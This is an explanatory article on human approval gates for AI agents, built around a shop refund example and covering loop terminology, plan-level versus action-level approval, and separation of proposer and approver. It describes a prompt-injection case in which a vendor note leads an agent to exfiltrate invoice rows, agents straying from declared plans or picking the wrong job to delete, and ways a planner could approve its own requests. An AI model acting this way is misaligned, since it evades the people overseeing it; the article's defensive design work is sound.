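# Human approval gates for AI planners: separating who proposes from who approves

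## What an approval gate is and where the person stands

An approval gate is a point in an automated process where a proposed action cannot proceed until a person with authority over it has made a decision. A bank that requires a second signature on large transfers has one. Software companies now put such gates in front of AI agents, which are programs built around a language model. Given a goal, an agent works out a series of steps and takes them with tools. It may query a database, edit files, pay out money or write to customers. Because the agent chooses its own steps, nobody can list beforehand everything it might do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, conclude that somebody has to judge an agent's actions while it runs, because tests before release cannot cover them all.

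Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* describes a simple approval gate. In Jira, the work-tracking program Atlassian sells, a team can hold a piece of an agent's work at an approval step until a named person accepts or declines it. Jira records who decided and when.

### One task, with a gate and without

Suppose an online shop has charged some of its customers twice for delivery. The head of customer support asks an AI agent to find them, refund them and apologise. She is the *requester*, the person who gives the task. The agent is the *planner*, the AI system that works out and proposes actions towards the goal. The shop's finance manager is the *approver*, who has the authority to accept, change or refuse a proposal. The *executor* stands between the planner and the money. It is the software that carries out an approved action and holds the access rights for it,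 in this case a small payment service with the password to the card processor.

The planner drafts a plan to query the order database, issue the refunds, and send the emails. The query only reads data, so the shop lets it run without approval. It returns 412 customers owed $8 each, $3,296 in all. The planner then proposes the refunds, and the gate stops the executor from paying them until the finance manager approves. He receives a request with the list and the total, and remembers that his team has already repaid 31 of these customers, who had phoned to complain. He removes them and approves the remaining 381 refunds, $3,048 in all, which the executor pays. The planner then proposes the emails. The manager reads and approves the text, and the executor sends them.

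Take the gate away and the run begins identically, with the same plan, the same query and the same 412 names. The refunds leave within seconds and the emails follow. Thirty-one people have their money twice, and the shop can either lose $248 or write to them again. On a busier afternoon the finance manager might have missed the thirty-one in the gated run as well. What the gate secured was that no money moved before he had answered the request. (Even that much depends on a pause which the planner cannot get around.)

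These four terms name roles, and one person can fill two of them. With many agents, the person who sets the task also gets the permission requests, which Mitchell and colleagues think blurs the line between user and overseer. If the head of support approved her own refunds, the shop would still have a gate, but approvals would no longer draw on what the finance manager remembers of the telephone calls.

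### In, on and out of the loop

The loop in these phrases is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting by which a person or machine keeps an aircraft level or a boiler at its set temperature. Pilots once did this themselves by continuously moving the controls and throttles. Later they gave a computer a heading, an altitude and a route, and watched it fly. Engineers call this supervisory control, and *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes the modern cockpit as an example. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) characterised the resulting jobs as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

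Thomas Sheridan, the engineer whose account of supervisory control Olson follows, divided the supervisor's work into planning, teaching (giving the machine its instructions), monitoring, intervening and learning. He did not list approval as a separate stage. An autopilot hardly needs one, because a pilot who dials in a new altitude has already given the order. An AI agent, however, chooses steps that its user never specified, so the user still has something to approve. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and identified seven stages instead of Sheridan's five, including separate stages for waiting and reviewing.

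The distinction between having a human in, on or out of the loop became prominent in the debate on autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, sorted robotic weapons by how much humans are involved in their actions. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". With a human on the loop, it does so "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions". With the human out of the loop, it does so "without any human input or interaction".

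Governments did not all use the same categories. The United States issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2013) matched the directive's terms to the three loop terms. The directive's term for an on-the-loop weapon was "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", and its wider category, "autonomous weapon system", included both supervised weapons and those with no human at all.

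For AI agents the definitions carry over with little change:

- A human is **in the loop** if nothing happens until a person agrees.
- A human is **on the loop** if the system acts while a person watches and can stop it.
- A human is **out of the loop** if the system acts with nobody watching, so that any check comes afterwards.

The finance manager is in the loop if he must approve the refunds before the executor pays them. If he watches the refunds on a screen as they go out and can stop them, he is on the loop. If he learns of them from the monthly statement, he is out of the loop. Requesting the refunds does not put the head of support in the loop. Atlassian makes the same point about Jira, where assigning a task to an agent starts the agent, and the team has to add the checkpoint separately.

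Many writers use "human in the loop" more loosely. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to people who give feedback, check output or label data. They trace the phrase to several fields: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. In that broad sense, somebody who rates the agent's emails a week later is also in the loop. An approval gate fits the autonomous weapons usage, in which a person gives the command before the system acts.

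### If the human approves, unless the human objects

Some machines act if a person agrees, and others act unless a person objects. The two can look much the same on a screen, but engineers had distinguished them by the late 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater machines. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book on the field, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale did not help anyone design a system, but the 1978 report had not set out to do that.

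The original table ran to three pages, and later authors usually quote a condensed version. In that version, levels 1 to 4 leave the action to a person, while at level 10 the machine does everything without direction. The boundary that matters for an approval gate is in the middle of the scale, and it is clearest when the finance manager is unavailable.

| Level | What the computer does | What becomes of the refunds while he is at lunch |
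|---|---|---|
| 4 | Recommends one course of action | They remain a suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | They wait |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | They go out when the time is up |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | They go out at once, and he returns to a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | They go out at once, and he hears of it if he asks |

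An approval gate is level 5, where the system acts only if a person approves. At level 6 the system acts unless the person vetoes the action in time, so if nobody responds, the action goes ahead.

In aviation, the two arrangements are called *management by consent* and *management by exception*. Under management by consent, the machine proposes goals and actions, and the operator decides on them before it goes ahead. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) studied Boeing 757 pilots in this role. Under management by exception, the machine or another party goes ahead by default, and the operator steps in when something looks wrong. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods) examined proposals for air traffic control in which aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths and the controller would manage exceptions. A controller who must clear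 each change of course manages by consent, while one who watches the traffic and calls only the aircraft that are converging manages by exception.

To place any real system, then, suppose that the person does nothing at all. If the action stays undone, the system runs on consent.

### The "human-on-the-loop approval gate"

Taken literally, the phrase is a contradiction, because at a gate nothing happens until the approver decides, while a person on the loop watches actions already under way. The phrase can still describe a sensible arrangement if one specifies what the person approves.

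The shop could put a gate on every action. The finance manager would then answer 825 requests (one for the query, 412 for the refunds and 412 for the emails) and be in the loop throughout. Or the shop could use plan-level approval, which puts a single gate on the plan. The manager reads the list of intended steps and accepts it once, and the executor carries them out without asking him again. He is in the loop for the plan, since nothing starts until he approves it, and on the loop for each step as long as he watches the refunds go out and can halt them. If he accepts the plan and goes home, he is out of the loop for the steps.

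A "human-on-the-loop approval gate" is best read as a system in which a person must approve the plan before it runs and the steps are supervised as they run. The phrase could also describe a system that announces each action and proceeds unless a person objects, which is level 6 and has no approval gate. A buyer or auditor who sees the phrase needs to ask what requires approval before it proceeds and who supervises the rest.

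### Ten minutes of silence

Suppose the shop gets tired of waiting and adds a rule that a request counts as approved if nobody answers it within ten minutes. This is arguably still a gate, because the money is still held and the finance manager can refuse. Somebody in the company also chose the rule deliberately, so in a way a person has agreed.

But that person agreed to a kind of action in advance, which makes the agreement a standing rule. Nobody has agreed to these 412 refunds. If the request arrives as the finance manager leaves for lunch, a timer releases the money after ten minutes, though no one has seen the list. This is management by exception with a short window for objections, and during those ten minutes the manager is at best on the loop. He might have read the request and decided to let it through, but the system can't distinguish that from his being away, so he would have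 to signal his consent explicitly.

On days when he answers within the ten minutes, the arrangement works exactly as a gate would. It still isn't a gate, because the system allows payment without a decision. Reversing the default would make it one. If ten minutes passed without an answer, the request would lapse, the refunds would stay unpaid, and the planner would have to propose them again. The drawback is delay, which the shop was presumably trying to avoid.

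### A stop button that nobody is watching

The other hard case is a screen that shows each refund as it goes out, with a button to halt the run, in an office where everyone has gone home. A human is nominally on the loop. Human Rights Watch faced the same problem with weapons. Its term "fully autonomous weapon" includes weapons with a human nominally on the loop if supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of it. By that reasoning, the finance manager is out of the loop here because he isn't watching. He would also be out of the loop if he were watching with his hand on the button but all 412 refunds went out in four seconds, because he wouldn't have time to intervene.

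This makes the on-the-loop category a matter of degree, which is awkward for a definition. A person who checks the screen every half hour is supervising a process that takes days, but not one that takes minutes. Whether someone is on the loop also depends on how fast the actions happen and how easily they can be undone.

The same argument partly undermines an approval gate. Human Rights Watch quotes Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons, as saying that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". An approver who accepts everything unread is only formally in the loop. But a gate and a stop button fail differently when the person is absent. Refunds stop when nobody is there to approve them, and somebody soon asks where they are, whereas they keep going out when nobody is watching the stop button, so the shop may not notice the absence for months.

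### What a gate is not

A *sandbox* is a closed-off environment that limits what an action can reach. The shop might give the planner a copy of the payment system filled with invented customers. There the planner can issue any number of refunds without permission, because no real money moves. A sandbox limits the possible damage in advance, without anyone deciding whether to allow a particular action. It works well with an approval gate. The planner tries the refunds on the copy, and the finance manager sees the result before he lets the executor touch the real accounts.

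An *audit log* is a record of what the planner and the executor did, and of who approved it. With a log, the shop could trace the thirty-one double payments to the query that caused them, but the log could not have prevented them. Most gates need a log because a decision that leaves no record is hard to prove later. Logging alone does not stop any action, so Atlassian puts logs, audits and spot checks under "human out of the loop".

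*Review after the fact* adds a person who checks the log once the run is over. The next morning, an accountant might compare twenty refunds with the orders. She can correct only some of the mistakes she finds, because the shop can ask for money back but cannot unsend an email.

People also use "review" for a check that comes earlier. In Atlassian's guide, it means checking an agent's output before it ships. A coding agent writes its changes in a sandbox and submits them as a pull request, a proposed change to a program that a person examines before it is merged into the main code. If the change cannot be merged without that person's acceptance, the merge has an approval gate, even though the agent wrote every line without asking.

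*Escalation*, in which the agent hands a case to a person because it is unsure or lacks information, overlaps with a gate in a similar way. If the planner alone judges when it is unsure, there is no gate, because it can proceed where a person would have wanted to be asked. Atlassian advises against relying on an agent's own sense of its confidence and recommends fixed triggers, such as a change above a set size. Such a trigger can become a gate. For example, if the shop requires the finance manager to decide on every refund over $100, those refunds wait for him however confident the planner is.

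## What gets approved: one action, a whole plan or a standing rule

An approver can approve one action, a whole plan or a standing rule. *Action-level approval* covers one concrete step, such as a command or a payment, and *plan-level approval* covers the whole list of intended steps at once. A *standing rule* sets in advance whether a kind of action is allowed, requires asking or is forbidden. For example, if the shop lets refunds under $100 go out and holds the rest for the finance manager, somebody has already approved the small refunds as a group.

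### The refunds at three sizes

Suppose the finance manager approves payments one at a time. He gets a request to pay $8 to the card behind one particular order. He knows the tool, the payee and the amount, and his yes commits the shop to $8. If he recognises the customer as one of the thirty-one his team has already repaid, he refuses. He learns very little about where the request came from, though. If the planner's query had also swept up people who paid for delivery twice because they ordered twice, their refunds would look exactly like the others. (An action need not be small. The request he answered in the gated run, with 412 names and one total, was a single batch payment.)

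Now suppose he approves the plan before the planner has queried the order database. The plan is to find the customers, refund them and email them. He learns what the planner is trying to do and in what order. Because the query hasn't run, he can't see the names, the number of customers or the total, so he can't know about the thirty-one. His approval commits the shop to refunding and emailing whoever the query returns. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests authorising some limited exploration first, letting the agent use what it learns to form a plan, and treating any wider access as a separate request. For the shop, that means letting the query run and then approving a plan with the list attached.

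With a standing rule, he may decide months before anyone makes the delivery mistake. The rule might allow any refund of up to $10 for a double charge, paid to the card used for the order. All 412 refunds fit that rule, including the thirty-one. When he writes it, he knows nothing about these customers, and he commits the shop to every payment that fits, including next year's, until somebody changes the rule.

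Rules can also conflict. Suppose someone carelessly wrote the first rule to cover any refund up to $10, and a second rule forbids refunds to any card other than the original one. An $8 refund to a new card matches both. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) resolves such conflicts by having the software apply the rules that forbid first, then the rules that allow, and send whatever remains to a person.

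People seem to write many standing rules just to make the requests stop. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system). Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% who allowed an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever script the agent gives it, so the second kind of rule also permits nearly everything. The post announces an automated replacement for permission requests, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to make the old arrangement look bad, but a count of settings files leaves little room for interpretation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives permission to run code formatters as an example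 of a narrow rule that stays in force under the automated reviewer, which sets broad rules aside. A 113-person comparison, described among the experiments below, directly tested whether standing rules lead to better decisions.

### The argument for approving the plan

Plan-level approval looks like a sensible middle course, and some products already use it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) credits a system called ACE with formalising the idea, and notes that Devin, a coding agent, stops once for its plan and again for the pull request. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

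1. One decision on a plan replaces many decisions on single steps, so the approver gets fewer requests.
2. An approver with fewer requests gives each one more attention.
3. A plan shows what the steps are for, and a single step usually doesn't.
4. The approver reads the plan before anything has happened, so an error found there has done no harm.

If all of this holds, the approver stops more errors with less work.

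Approving the whole plan cuts the shop's requests from 825 to one, but it puts more at stake in that one answer. A careless yes to a single payment costs at most $8, while a careless yes to the plan releases $3,296 and 412 emails. A manager who approves payments one at a time also has hundreds of later chances to notice a problem, but once he has approved a whole plan he has none unless he watches the run. Every change to the plan that needs a new approval also adds a request, which reduces the saving.

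A request to pay one customer $8 gives no sign that 411 more are coming, or why. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) show how much a single request can leave out. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Partway through, planted instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation, one that a reviewer can recognise only by relating the action to earlier steps.

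Hossain and colleagues also ran an exploratory experiment that varied what reviewers saw, with 20 volunteers per interface. People who saw only a short description of the pending action approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. People who also saw the exact arguments, the user's original restriction and a full log of the run approved 39 of 120.

So an approver does better with more information than the step alone, but that information need not be a plan. The plan for the invoices would have ended with sending a summary to the auditor, and it would have been accurate when the user approved it. The raw rows got into the file during the run, and only the file's history shows that they are there.

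### Do people look harder at plans?

Anthropic has the most striking production figures on this. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users refuse it 39% of the time. They refuse only 3% of individual permission requests and accept the other 97%. (Anthropic's March post put the share accepted at 93%. Neither post explains how the company counted, so the rise could come from the users, the software or the method.)

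A refusal rate of 39% suggests that many people read the plans rather than approving them by reflex. It does not show that they catch more errors, because the refusal rate depends on both the *catch rate* (the share of wrong proposals that the approver stops) and the *false rejection rate* (the share of good proposals that the approver refuses). If users see 1,000 plans, of which 100 are wrong, and refuse 390, those 390 could include all of the wrong plans or none of them.

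Users also have many reasons to refuse a good plan. A developer may prefer a different library, want a smaller change, or realise on reading the plan that she forgot to mention something. Refusing takes little effort, since the agent writes another plan, and many users probably do it to steer the agent. Hardly anyone has a preference about a request to list the files in a folder. Most permission requests are probably also harmless, as Anthropic itself says. If 1% of them were wrong, users could stop every wrong one and still refuse only 3% of all requests.

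To find out whether reviewing plans stops errors, one needs plans whose errors are known beforehand.

### Six everyday tasks

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) ran such an experiment with 248 people recruited online. Each participant worked through six tasks with an AI assistant in a simulated environment, where no real money moved. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each main step into one action.

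Three tasks came with flawed plans (exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair) and three with correct plans (setting alarms, booking a return flight and arranging a trip to Japan). Participants in a pilot study had rated the first three tasks as risky and the others as less risky, so this design can't separate the effects of risk from those of plan quality.

He and colleagues varied users' control over planning and execution independently, which gave four groups of 60 to 64 people. In planning, participants either took the assistant's plan as it stood or could edit it by adding, deleting, rewriting and splitting steps. In execution, they either accepted whatever the assistant did or checked each action before it ran, when they could let it proceed, send feedback or replace it with their own. Checking each action is close to action-level approval. Editing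 the plan is a little further from plan-level approval, because participants could change a plan but not reject it outright.

**Plan quality.** The researchers graded every plan from 1 to 5. Untouched plans averaged 3.8, and plans that participants could edit averaged 3.6 and 3.7 in the two groups, so editing slightly lowered quality overall. It helped in the currency task, where the grade rose from 2.0 to 2.3 and 2.4, but it lowered the grades of the repair plan and all three plans that were correct to begin with. Part of this may come from the format, since plans lost marks for steps that broke the assistant's rules, which were new to the participants.

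**Task outcome.** The assistant reached a correct result in 54% of tasks with no human involvement, 53% when people checked the actions, 47% when they edited the plans and 56% when they did both. None of these overall differences was statistically significant. The single tasks are more informative:

| Task | What was wrong | No involvement | Checked actions | Edited plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
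| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one step, so the assistant dropped one | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarms | Nothing | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct plan, but the assistant often picked an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

The currency task could succeed only if someone changed the plan, and most people who had the chance to do so didn't. In the Japan task, the plan was fine and the mistake came later. Editing the plan couldn't fix that mistake, but checking the action sometimes did.

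After seeing each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to give a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a top-graded plan or distrusted a worse one. About half of the judgements were calibrated in every group, so editing the plans did not make people better judges of them. Among participants who took a flawed plan as it stood, between 79% and 97% trusted it, depending on the task and the group. One wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". Trust in the results of execution was calibrated about 65% of the time, again with no significant difference between the groups.

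Involving people in planning also raised their mental demand, time pressure and frustration. He and colleagues conclude that involving people in execution helped more consistently than involving them in planning, although even the gain from execution was significant only for the trip to Japan.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old. Its success rates therefore have no bearing on current planners, which would be unlikely to fail at a task involving an alarm clock. The findings about how people judge a tidy, confidently worded, numbered list still apply, and if anything a better model writes more convincing ones. Professionals reviewing plans in their own field, with their own money at stake, might do better than online participants with a bonus of five pence for each good plan. Still, the result counts against the idea that people will check a plan carefully just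 because it is a plan.

### A plan is a forecast

The more basic problem with approving plans is that a plan describes what the planner intends to do, while the approver needs to know what it will do. A plan is not always a faithful guide to what will happen, though some developers treat it as one. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, 235 of the 717 runs with a top-graded plan still ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of those failures, the assistant chose the right action but filled in a wrong value, which is like refunding $80 when the plan had $8. In nearly all the rest, it failed to produce a valid action.

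*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents follow their own plans. Three openly available models wrote a plan and then worked towards the goal one step at a time, with the plan in view but nothing to enforce it. On benchmarks for household tasks, web tasks and software repair, between 12% and 45% of runs carried out the declared steps in the declared order, depending on the model and the benchmark. (The abstract gives 22–45%, but one model's figure for software repair was 12%.) On a fourth benchmark, a set of simulated websites, 42% to 68% of runs did so.

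The models were much less likely to follow long plans than short ones. On the first three benchmarks, they followed between a third and nine-tenths of their shortest plans but at most 11% of plans with more than ten steps, though some of those groups were small. This is a problem for plan-level approval, which saves the most approval requests when plans are long.

These percentages don't measure how often planners depart from their plans in dangerous ways. The test allowed any number of extra actions between the declared steps, so it would have counted a run as faithful if it made every approved refund and added an unlisted payment, but not if it skipped a harmless lookup. The three models were also much weaker than the strongest available in 2026. Many departures are also desirable. For example, a planner should adapt if it finds that fourteen of the customers' cards have expired.

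One answer is to have software hold the agent to its plan. Oota and colleagues built executors that enforce the structure of the chosen plan, and success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repair. So enforcement doesn't have to reduce performance. However, some of these executors revise the plan as they go, and the kind that did best on the household tasks carries out several complete plans and keeps the best result. That works in a simulated kitchen, but a shop can't issue the refunds in several ways and then choose which result to keep.

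### When a new approval is due

If the planner must sometimes depart from the plan, the approval needs clear limits, and the system has to detect when an action falls outside them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* treats the user's approval as covering a decision, which may take several tool calls to carry out. A further call needs no new approval while it stays within that decision's scope. Paying the customers in a different order is within scope, and so is retrying a payment that failed because the network dropped, provided the executor can make sure that the first attempt did not go through.

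Four kinds of change should send the planner back to the approver:

| What changes | How it might happen with the refunds | Why the earlier yes does not cover it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Fourteen cards have expired, and the planner turns to the tool that issues store credit | The manager agreed to give money back, which is a different promise to the customer |
| The recipient | A customer writes in asking for the refund on another card | The money could go to a stranger |
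| The amount | A second run of the query returns 460 customers, or $3,680 | The manager agreed to $3,296 |
| The data source | The planner cannot match some orders and opens the support inbox | Outside text can carry planted instructions, and private details can end up in the emails |

The data source is probably the easiest to overlook, because reading seems harmless. In the invoice example, the user had allowed both the tool and the recipient, but the file's contents had changed. A gate that compares only payees and amounts would let the action through.

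The comparison belongs in the executor or other software that the planner can't alter. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient that the person reviewed, and check again if any of them changes. Their monitor returns "allowed", "violation" or, when the record is too incomplete to tell, "unknown". In the cautious setting they tested, the gate blocks unknown cases as well as violations. In the shop, a refund whose origin the executor can't trace would therefore wait for a person.

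*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) instead has the agent review its own work. Before running a plan, the agent looks for ambiguities and asks the user about any consequential choice that remains unresolved. After a tool failure or a material adjustment, it reviews its work again before reporting back. Checking after tool failures is sensible, since that is when a planner starts to improvise. But this later review comes at the end of the response, when a payment may already have gone out, and it relies on the agent to recognise an adjustment as material.

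Agents sometimes misjudge how far a user's consent extends. Anthropic describes a case from its internal incident log in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had approved a cancellation, but nobody had approved that job as the target.

All of this adds approval requests. If the shop sets the limits so tightly that every expired card triggers a new request, it is almost back to approving each payment individually.

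### One approval for a whole campaign

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry laboratory in Toronto that has built an approval system around a real instrument. A person approves a set of limits, and the agent chooses its steps within them. This kind of approval falls between a plan and a standing rule. Like a rule, it covers a kind of action, but only for one purpose and up to a fixed quantity.

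The task was to find out which of six oxidants, at which strength, makes the most of a certain dye. The chemists prepared 28 small samples on a plate, and the agent's job was to choose samples for measurement, interpret the results and decide what to measure next. It works as follows:

1. The researcher describes what the campaign should achieve, and the agent drafts the limits: the objective, the measure of success, the measurement method, the volume per injection, the maximum number of injections and the samples it may use. (One injection is one measurement of one sample.)
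2. The researcher sees these limits on a card and approves or denies them. A separate switch allows the agent to operate the instrument at all.
3. The agent picks a sample and submits a request, without asking anyone.
4. Software checks the request against the approved limits, and also checks that the method is on the laboratory's own list and that the instrument is free. If a check fails, the agent gets an error message with the reason.
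5. The result comes back, the agent analyses it and chooses again, until it has met the objective or used up the injections.

The agent can't approve a campaign or reach the instrument except through these checks. The researcher can withdraw permission at any time.

In the physical campaign, the longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, and in that time the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results under one approval. Out of 465 tool calls in all, the software refused or deferred 12. In nine of these, the agent had repeated a call, queued a sample twice, or found the instrument busy or its queue full. The other three concerned the researcher's authority more directly. The agent tried once to inject a sample before the researcher had switched execution on, and twice to start a campaign that already existed, which would have put a second set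 of limits on the same experiment.

The software never had to refuse an unapproved method, an unlisted sample or an injection over the limit. So the campaign shows that an agent can do useful work within approved limits, but it provides little evidence of how well those limits work when an agent tries to exceed them. Liu and colleagues did not test the emergency stop either.

The one change to the limits came from the researcher, who decided about twenty minutes after approving the campaign to have every sample measured and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. The researcher was entitled to make it, and the campaign ended up using exactly 20 injections. But a limit that someone can change outside the approval gate is weaker than it looks, and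 people will change limits because they learn things once the work has started. The obvious fix is to treat an amendment like any other request, showing the old and new figures side by side and requiring fresh approval before the new one takes effect.

The shop could copy this design. The finance manager would approve refunds of $8 each, made only through the card processor and to the card that paid for the order, for at most 412 customers and $3,296 in total, until midnight. The executor would check every payment against those terms, and any of the four changes above would make it stop and request approval again. Liu and colleagues point out that their checks control which actions reach the instrument, but do not assess whether a proposed experiment is hazardous. The refund terms have the same weakness, because the thirty-one customers who have already been refunded meet all of them. The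 executor would pay those customers again unless the manager had checked the names before approving.

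## Separating the right to propose from the right to approve

Limits on a plan do little if the planner can approve its own requests to exceed them. *Role separation* means that no single party can both propose and authorise an action. Banks worked this way long before AI agents existed, and computer scientists had named the idea by 1975.

### Two keys, two people

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), listed principles for designing secure computers. One of them, *separation of privilege*, holds that a lock which needs two keys is more robust than a lock which needs one. The owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organisations, and from then on "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Their examples were the safe-deposit box in a bank and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both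 give the correct command. (They credited Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, with pointing out in 1973 that the idea applies to computers.)

An AI planner can produce all three kinds of failure. Paying the thirty-one customers a second time would be an accident. Hossain and colleagues described a deception, in which the vendor's note led an agent to copy raw invoice rows. A planner would breach its user's trust if it pursued an aim other than the one the user gave it.

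Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, took their version from accounting. They argued that armies care most about secrecy, while most companies care more that their records are true. *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge text, describes the obvious way to check a record, which is to count the stock or the money and compare. In Clark and Wilson's example, buying something takes four steps: authorising the order, recording that the goods arrived, recording the invoice, and authorising the payment. An employee who can do all four can order from a company that doesn't exist and pay it, but if a different employee does each step, the fraud needs a conspiracy. Clark and Wilson called this *separation of duty*. Their basic rule was that a person who may create or certify a transaction may not also execute it.

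People can switch between proposing and approving. A clerk may prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, as long as he never issues a cheque for a voucher he prepared himself. Nash and Poland call this dynamic separation of duty, and report that real companies use it and software can enforce it efficiently. It helps small teams. For example, the shop's head of support and finance manager could approve requests from each other's agents.

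Later rulebooks made the idea routine. Control AC-5 in SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to identify the duties that need separating and to set access rights to match. It also recommends that staff who administer access rights not administer the audit records. Banks have a maker-checker rule, under which one employee enters a payment and another releases it.

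These rules were designed for human makers. A clerk who invents a supplier may lose his job, so most clerks take some care over a voucher before the checker sees it. An AI planner has no job to lose and can submit hundreds of requests while the checker reads one, so preventing bad requests depends more on the checker than it would with a human maker.

### Planners that only plan

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, brought a similar division into the AI safety literature with *The Open Agency Model* (2023). In his model, some AI systems generate alternative plans, others criticise them, and people choose. Further systems then carry out the chosen tasks within set budgets and schedules, so a system that generates plans never acts on them. Drexler proposed this as an alternative to the common picture of a powerful AI as a single agent that forms plans, picks one and carries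 it out in pursuit of its own goals. Large organisations don't work that way, and he thought AI systems needn't either.

Here the approver compares several plans instead of accepting or refusing one, as he would at an ordinary gate. Comparing plans can expose a weakness that he would miss in a single tidy plan, but it won't help if all the plans have the same flaw. If three plans for the refunds all leave out the customers' phone calls, the finance manager could still pay the thirty-one twice, whichever plan he chooses.

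Many agents already have a separate planner and executor but no approver. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* lists a "Plan-and-Execute" pattern in which one agent splits a task into parts and other agents carry them out with tools. The diagram resembles Drexler's, but if the executing agents do whatever the planner sends them, nobody has authorised their actions. The paper lists the approval gate as a separate pattern, which a developer has to add.

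### Which roles can one party combine?

In the refund example, the planner, the requester, the approver and the executor are four different parties. Real systems often give two of these roles to the same party, and the consequences depend on which two are combined.

The planner must not be able to approve its own proposals. If it works through a web browser where the finance manager is still logged in to the approval page, it can click "Approve" itself. If the approval rules are in a settings file that it can edit, it can get the same result by changing them. So the approver needs a login that the planner can't reach, and the rules need to be stored somewhere the planner can't write.

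Having the same party request and approve a task is far more common than separating the two roles, and many products do it by default. The approval gate remains, but nobody has checked whether the task itself was right.

Suppose the approver is also the executor. The finance manager holds the password for the card processor and pays the approved refunds himself. He could mistype an amount or pay someone nobody had proposed to pay, so one careless or dishonest person could again move money alone. With a separate executor, the manager can approve only refunds that someone has proposed, and the executor can pay only those he has approved. Developers merge these two roles whenever they copy a command from a chat window and run it themselves. That is usually fine on their own machines, though it leaves no record linking the command they read to the one they ran.

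### How software enforces the gate

Appointing a finance manager as approver doesn't stop a planner from paying people. In the shop, the following has to be in place.

1. **The planner has no password for the card processor.** Only the executor has it, so the planner can pay someone only through the executor. Code is the usual loophole, because a planner that can't log in may still write a script that another program runs with full access. GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, guards against this with its coding agent, Copilot. When Copilot changes a project, the automated jobs that test the code wait until a person clicks a button, because those jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. Waiting also slows the work down, and in March 2026 GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators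 remove this gate.

2. **A program outside the model intercepts every payment call.** Saltzer and Schroeder called the general principle *complete mediation*: every attempt goes through the check, with no second route around it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built such a program as a proxy between the agent and its tools. It forwards a call, blocks it or holds it for a person. To know which calls to hold, it has a language model label each tool from its name and description. On 100 unfamiliar tools, a set that deliberately included ambiguous ones, the model's labels for what a tool does matched the human labels exactly for 69%. A shop with one payment tool can avoid this problem by simply listing the tool.

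3. **The software saves its place.** The finance manager may be at lunch, or on holiday. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, the documentation for a platform that the company sells, describes a pause that can last for months without keeping the agent running. When code written by the model reaches a gated call, the software records the call and its arguments and stops. After approval it runs the code again from the start, but takes the results of finished calls from a log instead of repeating them. Otherwise, approving the 200th refund might pay the first 199 again.

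4. **The approver sees the stored call.** The request shows him the tool, the payee and the amount that the executor will use. If he saw only the planner's description of the payment, he could approve an accurate description of the wrong call.

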